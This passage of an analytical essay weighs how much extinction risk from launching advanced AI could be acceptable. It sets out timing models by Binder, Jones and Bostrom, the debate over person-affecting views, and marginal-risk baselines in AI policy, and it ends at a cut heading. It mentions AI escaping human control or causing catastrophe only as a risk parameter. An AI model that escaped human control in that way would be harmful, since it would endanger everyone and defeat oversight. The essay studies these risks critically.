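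In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander made the positive case more forcefully, writing that he expected a future without AI to be "short and grim" (quoted in the EA Forum report). He thought engineered viruses would most likely kill everyone, and if they didn't, economic stagnation, authoritarian government and falling birth rates would gradually ruin civilisation. He estimated a chance of about 20% that AI would destroy the world, and a chance of more than 50% that a world without AI would end up dead or heading for Venezuelan-style decline within a century.

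These two numbers measure different things. Venezuela's economy collapsed, but millions of people still live there and the country could recover. Only the part of the 50% that represents extinction or permanent ruin belongs in the comparison, and Alexander didn't say how large that part was. He also thought short, well-designed pauses could make AI much safer without adding much danger from other sources, and he didn't conclude that developers should hurry.

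Alexander gave more detailed figures in *My AI Opinions* in June 2026. He estimated that during a 30-year pause in AI development, humanity would have a 5% chance of destroying itself through biological weapons, 5% through nuclear weapons and 5% through social decline. Together these are about 14%, or 0.5% a year, five times the background rate that Ord's estimates suggest. He calls the figures "fake numbers". He still puts the chance of doom from AI at about 20%, so he thinks a 30-year pause would probably be worth its risks, and he calls a pause of about five years a "no-brainer".

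## How the option of waiting changes the acceptable risk

The build-now-or-never rule leaves out the option most supporters of a pause want, which is to build advanced AI later. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction if launched today. Other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and a successful launch would remove them completely. Launching today gives a 90% chance of long-term survival, while never launching gives none, because a constant background risk eventually kills everyone. But if safety research cuts the AI risk by about 10% a year, waiting 23 years raises the chance to almost 97%, because humanity has a 97.7% chance of surviving the wait and the AI risk will have fallen to about 1%.

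### When to stop waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) credits Damon Binder with a simple model of this trade-off. The 2021 model assumes that a successful launch makes humanity permanently safe and a failed launch kills everyone. The only goal is to maximise the chance that humanity ends up safe.

Let δ be the yearly background hazard and P(t) the chance that a launch at time t succeeds. Humanity survives until t with probability e^(−δt), so the overall chance of ending up safe is

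V(t) = e^(−δt) × P(t)

Waiting slightly longer changes V at the rate e^(−δt) × (P′ − δP), where P′ is the speed at which P is rising. Waiting therefore helps as long as

P′/P > δ

The best time to deploy AI is when the proportional gain in the chance of success from another year of research equals the background risk over that year. If another year would raise the chance of success from 90% to 91%, the proportional gain is 1.1%, so waiting is well worth a background risk of 0.1%.

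Now suppose the AI risk, p = 1 − P, falls exponentially at a rate ρ. P then rises at the rate ρp, so the best moment comes when ρp = δ(1 − p). Rearranging gives

p = δ/(δ + ρ)

This is also the highest risk worth accepting, because in this model p can only fall. If the risk is already lower, the best time to launch is now. The table is calculated with ρ at 10% a year.

| Background hazard δ | Highest acceptable AI risk | Best wait if AI risk is now 1% | Best wait if AI risk is now 10% |
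|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million a year (Ord's natural rate) | 1 in 100,000 | 69 years | 92 years |
| 1 in 87,000 a year | 1 in 8,700 | 45 years | 68 years |
| 0.01% a year | 0.1% | 23 years | 46 years |
| 0.1% a year | 1% | 5 weeks | 23 years |
| 0.5% a year | 4.8% | None | 7 years |
| 1% a year | 9% | None | 11 months |

At a background hazard of 0.1%, the 1% AI system is almost exactly at the limit, because the five-week wait would improve humanity's chances by only about 1 in 2 million. At the same hazard, the now-or-never rule allowed a risk of up to 99% if AI cut the hazard a hundredfold, so the option of waiting greatly lowers the acceptable risk.

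When δ is small compared with ρ, the limit is nearly proportional to δ. Someone who thinks only nature threatens humanity should wait 69 years before launching the 1% system, while someone who accepts Scott Alexander's figure of 0.5% a year should launch it today.

Background risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 1% over ten years. It therefore isn't worth delaying a system with a 1% risk of catastrophe for longer than that, because the wait would add more risk than even the fastest safety research could remove.

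### When a government fears for its own survival

A nuclear war could destroy a country without killing everyone. A government might therefore put the yearly risk to itself at 1% when the risk to humanity is 0.1%. If it used the 1% figure for δ, it would launch AI at a risk of 9% instead of 1%. Binder warns that spreading safety techniques could then raise total risk by making AI just safe enough for such a government to launch.

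Suppose the AI risk is 20% and a new technique cuts it to 8%, so the government launches the AI at once. Without the technique, it would have waited about eight years, until the risk had fallen to 9%. If it would have launched then, the technique has done no harm.

The warning holds only if we also assume that something would have stopped the later launch. For example, the government might be in a crisis that would have passed within those eight years. Everyone could then have waited about 30 years in all, until the AI risk fell to 1%, and the combined risk from AI and other dangers would have been about 4%. The technique would double that combined risk. This could happen, but I would not expect it to describe most safety research.

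### When the assumptions fail

The 10% rate of safety progress (ρ) is a guess. The economist Li Gan points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. With δ at 0.1%, the limit rises from 1% to 9% if ρ is 1% a year, because waiting achieves less, and falls to 0.2% if ρ is 50%. Some of the risk may also be impossible to remove. If research can never bring the risk below 5%, the same calculation with ρ at 10% gives a limit of 5.9%.

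Progress may come in bursts. If researchers expect a breakthrough in ten years and little progress before then, P is barely rising today, and the test P′/P > δ favours an immediate launch even though waiting for the breakthrough would be better. A risk limit that accounted for the breakthrough would be lower.

AI might remove only part of the background risk. If a hazard h1 remains after a successful launch, and the aim is the longest expected survival, the limit becomes (δ − h1)/(δ + ρ). By Ord's estimates, ending nuclear war, environmental dangers and engineered pandemics would remove about 40% of the background risk. The limit then falls from 1% to 0.4%, and the launch of a system that now has a 1% risk should wait about nine years. If the background risk will shrink even without AI, waiting is less dangerous and the limit falls further. Bostrom expects the background risk to grow, because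 other powerful technologies are on the way.

Binder's model also assumes that everyone waits. If there is a 5% chance each year that somebody breaks the pause and launches a system with a 20% risk of catastrophe, the limit for a careful developer rises from 1% to about 7%, with δ at 0.1% and ρ at 10%. A pause that can't be enforced can therefore justify taking much more risk, but only if the 5% and 20% figures are right.

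Finally, people may learn how dangerous AI is while they wait. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models this and finds that holding back now preserves the option of stopping later. Suppose the 1% figure is an average, with a 95% chance that AI is harmless and a 5% chance that its risk is 20%. If waiting a year would reveal which is true, total risk would fall to about 0.3%, because people could launch at once if AI were harmless and keep working on safety if it were not. The limit for launching without that knowledge is correspondingly lower.

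However, some things can be learned only by building AI systems. *Technology Speed Limits* says the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because later systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. This is a reasonable point, but the safety of those systems is weak evidence about the safety of much more capable ones.

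### Pausing when AI is already dangerous

Delay is less attractive if the AI systems already in use are dangerous. Gan models a company during the 18 months in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at almost everything. Running the existing model creates a state hazard, and training a stronger one creates a step hazard. A pause stops the step hazard, but the state hazard continues.

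A short pause lowers total risk if

m × A > w

Here m is the fraction by which a month of safety research reduces later hazard, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of waiting. Like Binder's condition, this one compares the benefit of research with the harm of waiting.

Gan's example uses figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. At the start, m is 0.086, A is 1.39 and w is 0.002, so a month's pause removes about 0.117 of hazard. The benefit shrinks as the existing model gets more dangerous and less future hazard remains. After about month 16, a pause at the usual level of safety research adds risk.

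Pausing later is sometimes better than pausing at the start. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the 18 months, and half of what researchers learn early stops being useful, the best time to begin a year-long pause is month 9.

Gan also considers a regulator who promises to cap the monthly hazard and to delay development by no more than a year, so that a rival can't catch up. The cap in the example is about 5% a month across three companies, so one month at the cap carries nearly five times the risk of the 1% AI system. Even with a cap this high, no policy can guarantee that the regulator keeps both promises unless safety research is at least 57% as productive as the example assumes.

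One policy that works at 69% is to put all computing power into safety research for a year and then resume development. This leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, which is far lower than 75% but eight times Binder's limit at a background hazard of 0.1%. Because of the deadline, the regulator has to accept this higher risk. These results depend heavily on the AI Futures Project's judgments, which Gan adopts as a scenario without trying to estimate them independently.

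### Risking extinction for economic growth

Binder's model counts only survival, so it leaves out the wealth people miss while they wait. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk that wealth could justify.

In the first of two models, AI raises consumption by 10% for each year of use and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a person's annual consumption (10%/1%). In the US, a year of life is worth roughly $250,000, about six times annual consumption of roughly $40,000. The ratio rises as people get richer, so at some point they should switch the AI off.

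When they reach that point depends on how quickly extra money matters less as people get richer (diminishing marginal utility). Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and people should run the AI for 40 years, multiplying consumption by 55 and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefits of money diminish faster, with a curvature parameter γ of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the risk is 2% a year, they shouldn't use the AI at all in either case.

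Jones's second model has a one-off risk, so it applies directly to the 1% AI system. The table gives the highest acceptable risk. "Halved mortality" means AI also cuts the ordinary death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| Curvature γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, halved mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, halved mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
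| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is above 1, money can buy only a limited amount of wellbeing in a year. When γ is 2 or 3, Americans are already fairly close to that limit, so even infinite consumption would justify little risk. Longer lives would justify much more risk, because they add years of life and extinction takes years of life away.

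The 1% system passes in every cell, but it fails if people care more about the distant future, γ is 3 and AI doesn't lengthen lives. Jones finds a limit of 0.9% in that case. With halved mortality, the same concern for the future raises the limit to 91%, because future generations would live longer too. Part of that increase comes from holding the birth rate fixed, which makes the population grow faster forever when mortality falls. In a simpler example without this effect, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%.

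These limits still apply only if the choice is between building AI now and never building it. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until it is as safe as anyone can make it, and to apply the calculation then.

Tom Houlden extended the first model to include growth without AI and an optional pause. If the economy grows at 2% a year anyway, people have less to gain from AI, and with almost logarithmic utility the best length of time to use AI falls from 37 years to 15. Houlden then tested a six-month pause that would cut AI's yearly extinction risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, with AI growth at 30% a year. The pause was worthwhile only if utility was close to logarithmic and either people discounted the future lightly or the pause achieved the larger cut. Otherwise, the loss from delaying growth outweighed the benefit of lower risk.

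This seems to conflict with Binder's support for waiting because the two models assume different goals. In Houlden's version, people discount future wellbeing, so they lose something by getting rich six months later. In Binder's, the only harm from a delay is exposure to the background risk.

### Whether faster growth shortens the danger

Faster technological progress could also make humanity safer by getting it through a dangerous period sooner. Suppose the period lasts 100 years, with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year. The total risk is then 9.5%. If progress were twice as fast and the annual risk stayed the same, the period would last 50 years and the total risk would be 4.9%.

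Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, generalise this. If the hazard δ(A) depends only on the level of technology A, the total hazard is

∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

where Ȧ is the speed of progress. Raising Ȧ shrinks the total at every level, and stopping at any level with a positive hazard makes catastrophe certain eventually.

That alone gives no reason to think the danger will end. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who, as in Aschenbrenner's earlier model, spends more on safety as society gets richer. In the new model, better technology directly raises the hazard unless policy changes, which addresses much of Thorstad's complaint about the earlier model. The new model still assumes that the planner makes sensible decisions.

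The argument is about speeding up all technology together, which is different from racing ahead with AI alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology speeds up. Humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving forever if the technology index grows with the square root of time, but no chance if it grows with time to the power of 1.5.

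Their main result also concerns state risk. Bringing a risky experiment forward doesn't change the risk from the experiment itself if it is equally dangerous whenever it happens, but increases that risk if, as Binder assumes, safety research would have made it less dangerous in the meantime.

In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may well be high. This is a good argument against freezing all technology forever, but it is compatible with delaying advanced AI for a decade or two while medicine, safety research and the rest of the economy continue.

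### A delay of ten million years

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) makes the most extreme case for patience. If humanity could eventually settle other star systems, each second of delay would lose the chance of more than ten trillion human lives, even on a conservative estimate. But because galaxies last for billions of years, a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of what extinction would. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. If the future lasts a billion years, 1% of it is ten million years.

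A delay that long would make sense only if humanity were safe while it waited. At a natural extinction rate of 1 in a million a year, humanity would almost certainly die out during those ten million years, and the risk from the first 10,000 years would be enough to cancel the one-point gain. At a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, ten years would cancel it. So even someone who gives full weight to the distant future may have to launch AI within decades if waiting is dangerous enough.

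The argument also depends on counting people who don't yet exist. Bostrom accepts that someone who cares mainly about people alive today would have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that those people die of old age before the benefits arrive.

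## Counting the deaths of people alive today

In Binder's model, waiting is dangerous only because humanity might die out in the meantime. But about 170,000 people die every day, and some of them might have lived if advanced AI had arrived sooner and cured their diseases. Bostrom treats these ordinary deaths as the background risk in his 2026 working paper on when to launch superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities). Compared with these deaths, even a very large risk of extinction can look worth taking.

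Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient considering surgery. The operation could kill the patient that day, but without it the disease will kill them before long. He rejects the popular comparison with Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play goes on living, whereas everyone alive today will die of something.

### Whose interests count

The paper takes a person-affecting standpoint, which here means that it counts only the interests of people who already exist. Arrhenius (2009), in *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?*, sums up the underlying idea in the slogan that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone.

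In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer defends a version of this view by arguing that a drowning stranger has a complaint against you if you fail to rescue them, but nobody has a complaint if you fail to create a happy person. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* likens the failure to create someone to a victimless crime, but also notes that future lives could contain the same joy, knowledge and love that make ours valuable.

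*Against person-affecting views* (2009) describes a case in which everyone alive becomes sterile. Most people are unhappy about it, but life goes on until the last of them dies. If only existing people matter, the only bad thing about this outcome is their unhappiness. By the same reasoning, if an AI killed everyone, the only loss would be eight billion early deaths.

### Forty years against 1,400

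World life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom gives the average living person another 40 years. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of about 0.07% a year. If AI-designed medicine kept everyone at that rate, people would live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400. A launch that kills everyone with probability p then raises life expectancy if

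(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, which means p < 97%

More generally, let m0 and m1 be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and let q0 and q1 be the quality of life before and after. The limit is

p < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0)

This is the build-now-or-never formula, except that it uses people's death rates instead of extinction hazards and adjusts for quality of life. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%.

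The limit is much lower if AI does less for medicine. If it adds only 20 years, so that people have 60 left instead of 40, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The limit also depends on who gets the treatment. One reader of Bostrom's post on LessWrong considered a case where only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would then rise by less than five hours, and the limit would be about 1 in 80,000.

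Another reader pointed out that AI could do worse than kill people, for example by keeping them in permanent servitude. If a failed launch meant 1,400 years of life as bad as the years after a successful launch would be good, the limit would be 49%. But Bostrom notes that an AI that escapes human control might not kill everyone, so the limit on the probability of losing control could be higher than 97%.

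### How long to wait

Once delay is possible, the best policy is to wait until the AI risk has fallen to

(m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

where r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. Binder's approach gives the same expression when some hazard remains after launch, but there the background was an extinction risk of perhaps 0.1% a year. Here it is a death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, so the limit is much higher. The waits below are Bostrom's, apart from the 31 years, which corrects a misprint that a reader found.

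| Yearly fall in AI risk | Highest acceptable risk | Wait if risk is now 5% | Wait if 20% | Wait if 50% | Wait if 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The AI system with a 1% risk of extinction should launch at once in every row. Long waits make sense only if the risk is high and safety research is fairly slow. Very fast research soon lowers the risk enough to launch, while extremely slow research lowers it too little to justify waiting.

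However, a death rate of 2.5% a year is too high for the present population. Among eight billion people, it would mean about 550,000 deaths a day, three times the number Bostrom cites. The model spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now.

The actual death rate is just under 0.8% a year. If safety improves by 10% a year, using this rate lowers the risk limit for launching today from 19% to about 6%. Developers of a system with a 20% risk should wait roughly nine years instead of eight months, even allowing for people now alive being older by then. The 97% limit doesn't change, because it depends only on average life expectancy.

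Bostrom also considers people who care less about years far in the future. The next table assumes that safety improves by 10% a year and keeps his death rate of 2.5%. Each row after the first adds an assumption to the row above.

| Assumption | Limit if the choice is now or never | Wait if risk is now 20% | Wait if 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years count less, by 3% a year | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
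| Life after launch is twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
| Each extra year of life adds less value | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting at 3% has the largest effect on the now-or-never limit. It reduces 40 years of life to the equivalent of 18 and 1,400 years to the equivalent of 33, so there is much less to gain from the gamble.

The last row accounts for the fact that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom takes the strength of this effect from health economics. His figure implies that someone with 40 years left would refuse a coin flip for 80 years but accept one for a little over 100. I suspect many people would refuse that too. If so, their limits are lower than the table suggests.

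### Why hurry and then pause?

In the model so far, safety research proceeds at a steady pace. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once researchers can study the finished system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that.

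At these rates, the risk falls by nearly half in the first 16 months, then by less than a quarter of what is left over the following five years. The best pause is therefore 16 months if the finished system starts with a risk of 20% or 50%, and less than four months if it starts at 5%. No pause is best if it starts at 1%.

This also gives developers a reason to finish the system sooner. Suppose it is ten years away, the risk would be 20% today, and safety improves by 5% a year until the system exists. If nobody can speed up development, the best choice in the model is to pause for less than four months at the end of the ten years, by which time the risk is about 8%. If developers could build the system immediately, the best choice is to do so and then pause for 16 months, which leaves a final risk of about 10%.

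Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the model, the extra two percentage points of risk are worth accepting because the launch comes nine years earlier, and a fifth of people would die in those nine years at the model's assumed death rate. At the actual death rate, the share would be closer to 8%, which is still more than two points.

The strategy depends on the pause happening. Bostrom thinks the most attractive pause is one where the leading developer uses up its lead taking extra precautions, but he puts current leads at a few months, well short of 16. If developers hurry and the pause then falls through, they launch at the full 20% risk. The strategy also assumes the burst of safety progress, and some dangerous behaviour might be hard to study safely in a finished system.

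Pauses can go wrong in other ways. A pause that comes too early could make people less willing to pause again when it would help. One that exempts national security could push development into the military. Hardware could keep improving during a pause and make later AI progress more abrupt. A temporary ban could also become permanent. Bostrom says that, for these reasons, his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself.

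Safety tests can help developers decide when to end a pause. Bostrom models a developer who thinks seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, are equally likely. Each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, the developer runs a test that a system with a 20% risk would fail 20% of the time. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because systems that pass can launch earlier.

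### The old have more to gain from haste

Bostrom acknowledges that the best launch date differs from person to person. People who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose from a failed launch and may not live to see a later launch.

The acceptable risk varies widely with a person's chance of dying each year. If safety improves by 10% a year, someone with a 5% annual chance of dying, typical of a person of about 80 in a rich country, should accept an AI risk of up to 32% today. For someone with a 1% chance, typical of about 60, the limit is 8%. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that AI is supposed to bring, so in this model they lose nothing by waiting another year and should accept no AI risk today.

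This makes the person-affecting standpoint harder to apply than it looks from a single average. Pummer asks whether any particular person has a self-interested reason to object to an act. A 20-year-old could object to an early launch, and an 80-year-old to a late one. Adding up everyone's expected years resolves this conflict only by letting one person's gain cancel another's loss.

Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, since the old and sick have little time left. He doubts the objection that policy should give priority to the young because people over 70 have already had a full life. Much of what makes old age unappealing is poor health, which AI might cure. Even now, many old people value extra time highly. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange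 for excellent health.

Medicine might also extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom includes scenarios in which death rates fall before the launch, and finds that they justify longer waits. One LessWrong reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. If ordinary medicine doubled the average remaining life to 80 years, the limit in the model with 10% safety progress would fall from 19% to 10%.

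### A certain death for 97% of people

A footnote in the paper allows p to stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. Another reader of Bostrom's post inferred from this that if a 97% chance of killing everyone is worth taking, so is a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people, about 7.8 billion, and lets the rest live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that horrifying. The reader argued that the gamble is even worse than the certain launch for anyone who cares at all about future generations, because the surviving 3% could have children, while a failed gamble leaves nobody.

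Bostrom replied that the 97% figure is only the level of risk below which a launch raises life expectancy, and that calling such a risk "acceptable" could be highly misleading. He added that killing a random group of people may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that some people object to very unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance.

Those are reasonable distinctions, but the reply concedes that a gain in life expectancy isn't enough to make a risk tolerable. The problem also remains when delay is possible. The reader calculated that with a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 5% a year, the model implies launching at a risk of 32% instead of waiting a few more decades for the risk to become small.

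For the 1% system, the equivalent bargain is that 80 million people are certain to die and everyone else gets a very long life. That is less obviously monstrous, and some people might accept it, but they would probably want to know who had agreed to it.

### Children and the survival of humanity

Bostrom intended the paper as a partial account of what matters. He sets aside future generations, the moral status of digital minds and more exotic possibilities, such as our living in a simulation. In the LessWrong discussion, he said he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting standpoint is correct, but he thinks it may deserve some votes in a "moral parliament", where several ethical views share influence over a decision.

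Giving even a little weight to future people greatly lengthens the recommended wait before launch. One reader reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, but the risk of extinction at launch fell from 19% to about 6%.

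The LessWrong user habryka objected more fundamentally, comparing the standpoint to that of a sociopath who would kill anyone to avoid dying. The comparison is unfair, because the view counts all eight billion living people equally. He argues more convincingly that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on any slim chance of immortality, and we would probably not be here.

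Bostrom answered that governments also give little weight to people who might exist thousands of years from now, and spend much more on current citizens than on preventing climate change or managing nuclear waste. Another participant cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. But caring less about future people is different from not caring whether there are any. As habryka pointed out, most politicians would surely call universal infertility a catastrophe even if everyone alive could expect a happy life.

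Existing people also have wishes that a count of healthy years leaves out. Jan Kulveit, another participant, mentioned wanting one's children to be happy, wanting the world not to end and wanting to live in a world one understands. Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes. In the paper, he suggests that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because people who want a later launch for their children's sake may want an earlier one for their parents'. This works for relatives already alive, but no similar reason for an earlier launch offsets a wish to have great-grandchildren.

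### Who agrees to the operation?

The mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises Bostrom for not discussing whether humanity could refuse superintelligence the way a heart patient can refuse surgery. He argues that developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch superintelligence. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, which even he thinks may be too much.

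At 58, Häggström has more to gain from an early launch than most people, but he still finds the case for haste abhorrent. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000, and would find the offer absurd. That is a guess, and people might answer differently if they believed the offer was real. But if he is right, a policy that maximises healthy years would override what people want in favour of what is supposedly good for them.

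Bostrom told LessWrong readers that his analysis could inform the choice no matter who makes it, just as a doctor can explain the odds to a patient. He also expects the process that decides the outcome to be neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate. His argument defends the calculation, but it does not entitle developers to act on it.

Häggström also worries that policymakers will read the paper as endorsing haste, while Bostrom can always answer that he was only exploring one standpoint. When Kulveit raised a similar concern, Bostrom conceded that people might well quote the paper this way.

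A majority vote would be fairer than a decision by one company, but it would still expose the losing side to the risk. The result could also depend on the voters' ages. In a worldwide vote of self-interested adults, the many young people with decades ahead of them would have reason to wait, and the old and sick would have to accept a delay that some would not survive.

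## Choosing the world to compare with

Binder and Bostrom compare launching advanced AI with a world in which nobody has launched it. A developer about to release a system today doesn't have that alternative, because rivals have already released their own, and people have downloaded some of those systems to computers where nobody can delete them. Estimating how much risk a new system adds therefore requires first describing what the world would be like without it.

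Added risk, which AI companies usually call marginal risk, is the difference between two probabilities:

added risk = P(catastrophe with the system) − P(catastrophe without the system)

The first term on its own is the absolute risk. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the London nonprofit GovAI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider the difference easier to measure than the absolute risk. Catastrophes are too rare to provide much data, but testers can give two models the same tasks and compare the results. The second term is difficult to define because "without the system" can mean many things.

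### How the idea entered AI policy

The idea spread through a debate about open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds) anyone can download. Their developers can't take them back or see what people do with them. Some researchers warned that people could use such models to learn how to make dangerous pathogens, and others replied that people could already learn this on the internet.

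A policy brief by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), proposed measuring the risk of open models relative to closed models or older technology. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this into six steps. The analyst names the threat, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, presents evidence of the risk that open models add, assesses how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the assumptions.

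Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete. For example, a study might show that a model gives accurate information about a pathogen without testing whether a search engine does too. In their own trial assessments, they found that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, but they made that judgment in February 2024, long before systems like Astra. They found substantially more added risk from fake sexual images, because people could tune a model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop. The framework leaves out AI takeover, so Kapoor and colleagues did not design it for the kind of catastrophe that a limit on extinction risk has to cover.

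Later in 2024, NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, used marginal risk in a report on open models. NTIA counted a risk from open models only if it was greater than the risk from closed models, from other technology such as search engines, and from open models already in circulation. It added that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute an unsafe model.

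The last of those conditions is hard to test, because most research examines models that people can already download. So researchers might not find evidence that would justify restricting a model until after its release, when restriction is pointless. NTIA concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to restrict open weights, or to rule out doing so later.

### One model, seven baselines

Suppose a company wants to release a model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon. On average, one group tries to start a pandemic every ten years, and its chance of success depends on the best help it can get. That chance is 1% with web searches alone and 4.5% with the new model, so the yearly risk of a pandemic with the model is 0.45%. A regulator allows a model to add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk. These made-up numbers illustrate how much the baseline matters.

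| World without the new model | Best help for the group | Yearly risk in that world | Added risk, in percentage points | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No modern AI | Web search | 0.10% | 0.35 | No |
| Fixed past date | Models from 2023 | 0.12% | 0.33 | No |
| Developer's previous model | That model | 0.20% | 0.25 | No |
| Best models already available | A rival's closed model | 0.40% | 0.05 | Yes |
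| Only this developer stops | A rival's closed model | 0.40% | 0.05 | Yes |
| All developers stop | Open models already downloaded | 0.30% | 0.15 | No |
| Unaided human experts | A trained virologist | 1.00% | −0.55 | Yes |

The model passes three of the seven tests, and nothing about the model differs from row to row.

The first row counts risk that other models have already added as part of the new model's risk. Of the 0.35 points, 0.30 would exist even if the company didn't release the model, so banning the release would lower the yearly risk by only 0.05 points. That is the best argument for comparing a model with what is already available. But the group is four and a half times as likely to succeed as it would be without AI, and a regulator who looks only at the fourth row would miss this.

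A fixed past date differs from a world without modern AI because the world also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. If laboratory equipment has become cheaper since 2023, the increase in risk attributed to the model in a comparison with 2023 would include any risk added by the cheaper equipment.

"Only this developer stops" and "best models already available" give the same answer here because the table covers a single moment. The answers would differ if a rival were about to release something equally dangerous, in which case stopping would reduce the risk by less than 0.05 points. They would also differ if the company withdrew its older models when it stopped.

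The expert baseline is useful for judging whether a model has reached a dangerous level of skill, but it is a poor measure of risk. The terrorists in the example don't have a virologist, so a model half as good as one could still be the best adviser they have had. The negative number in the last row therefore doesn't mean that releasing the model would make anyone safer.

The fourth row also assumes that terrorists would find and use the best model on the market, which Williams and colleagues doubt. Attackers may not know which model is most helpful, or may find it awkward to switch. If half of the groups in the example would otherwise stick to web searches, the yearly risk without the new model is 0.25%. If the new model is then so famous that every group uses it, it adds 0.20 points and fails. Two models with different strengths may also be more dangerous together than either alone, and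 testing each separately would miss that.

When an AI system takes over a job that people or older software already do, another possible baseline is the process it would replace. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) use this baseline in *MARIA*, much as the French railway rule compares a new train with the old ones.

### What developers compare their models with

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) divides baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed AI developers' safety policies and found that they don't consistently specify which type they use. They recommend that developers state this clearly, because under a post-AI baseline every model can look safe while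 the total risk becomes unacceptable.

Company policies use different baselines, and their wording can leave the baseline unclear. According to *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a survey by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model's risk, before accounting for safeguards. Microsoft counted currently available tools, including open models. Amazon asked whether a model gives more help than "other publicly available research or existing tools", but Williams and colleagues can't tell whether those tools include rival models, which determines whether the model in the terrorism example passes.

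Researchers who quantify risks tend to choose a pre-AI baseline. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models attacks such as phishing and ransomware, first with no significant use of AI and then with every attacker using it fully. A pre-AI baseline is attractive partly because it can be estimated from years of incident reports. That advantage will fade, because every new report comes from a world where criminals have AI, and the older reports will become more outdated as the internet changes.

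### OpenAI's test of its own open model

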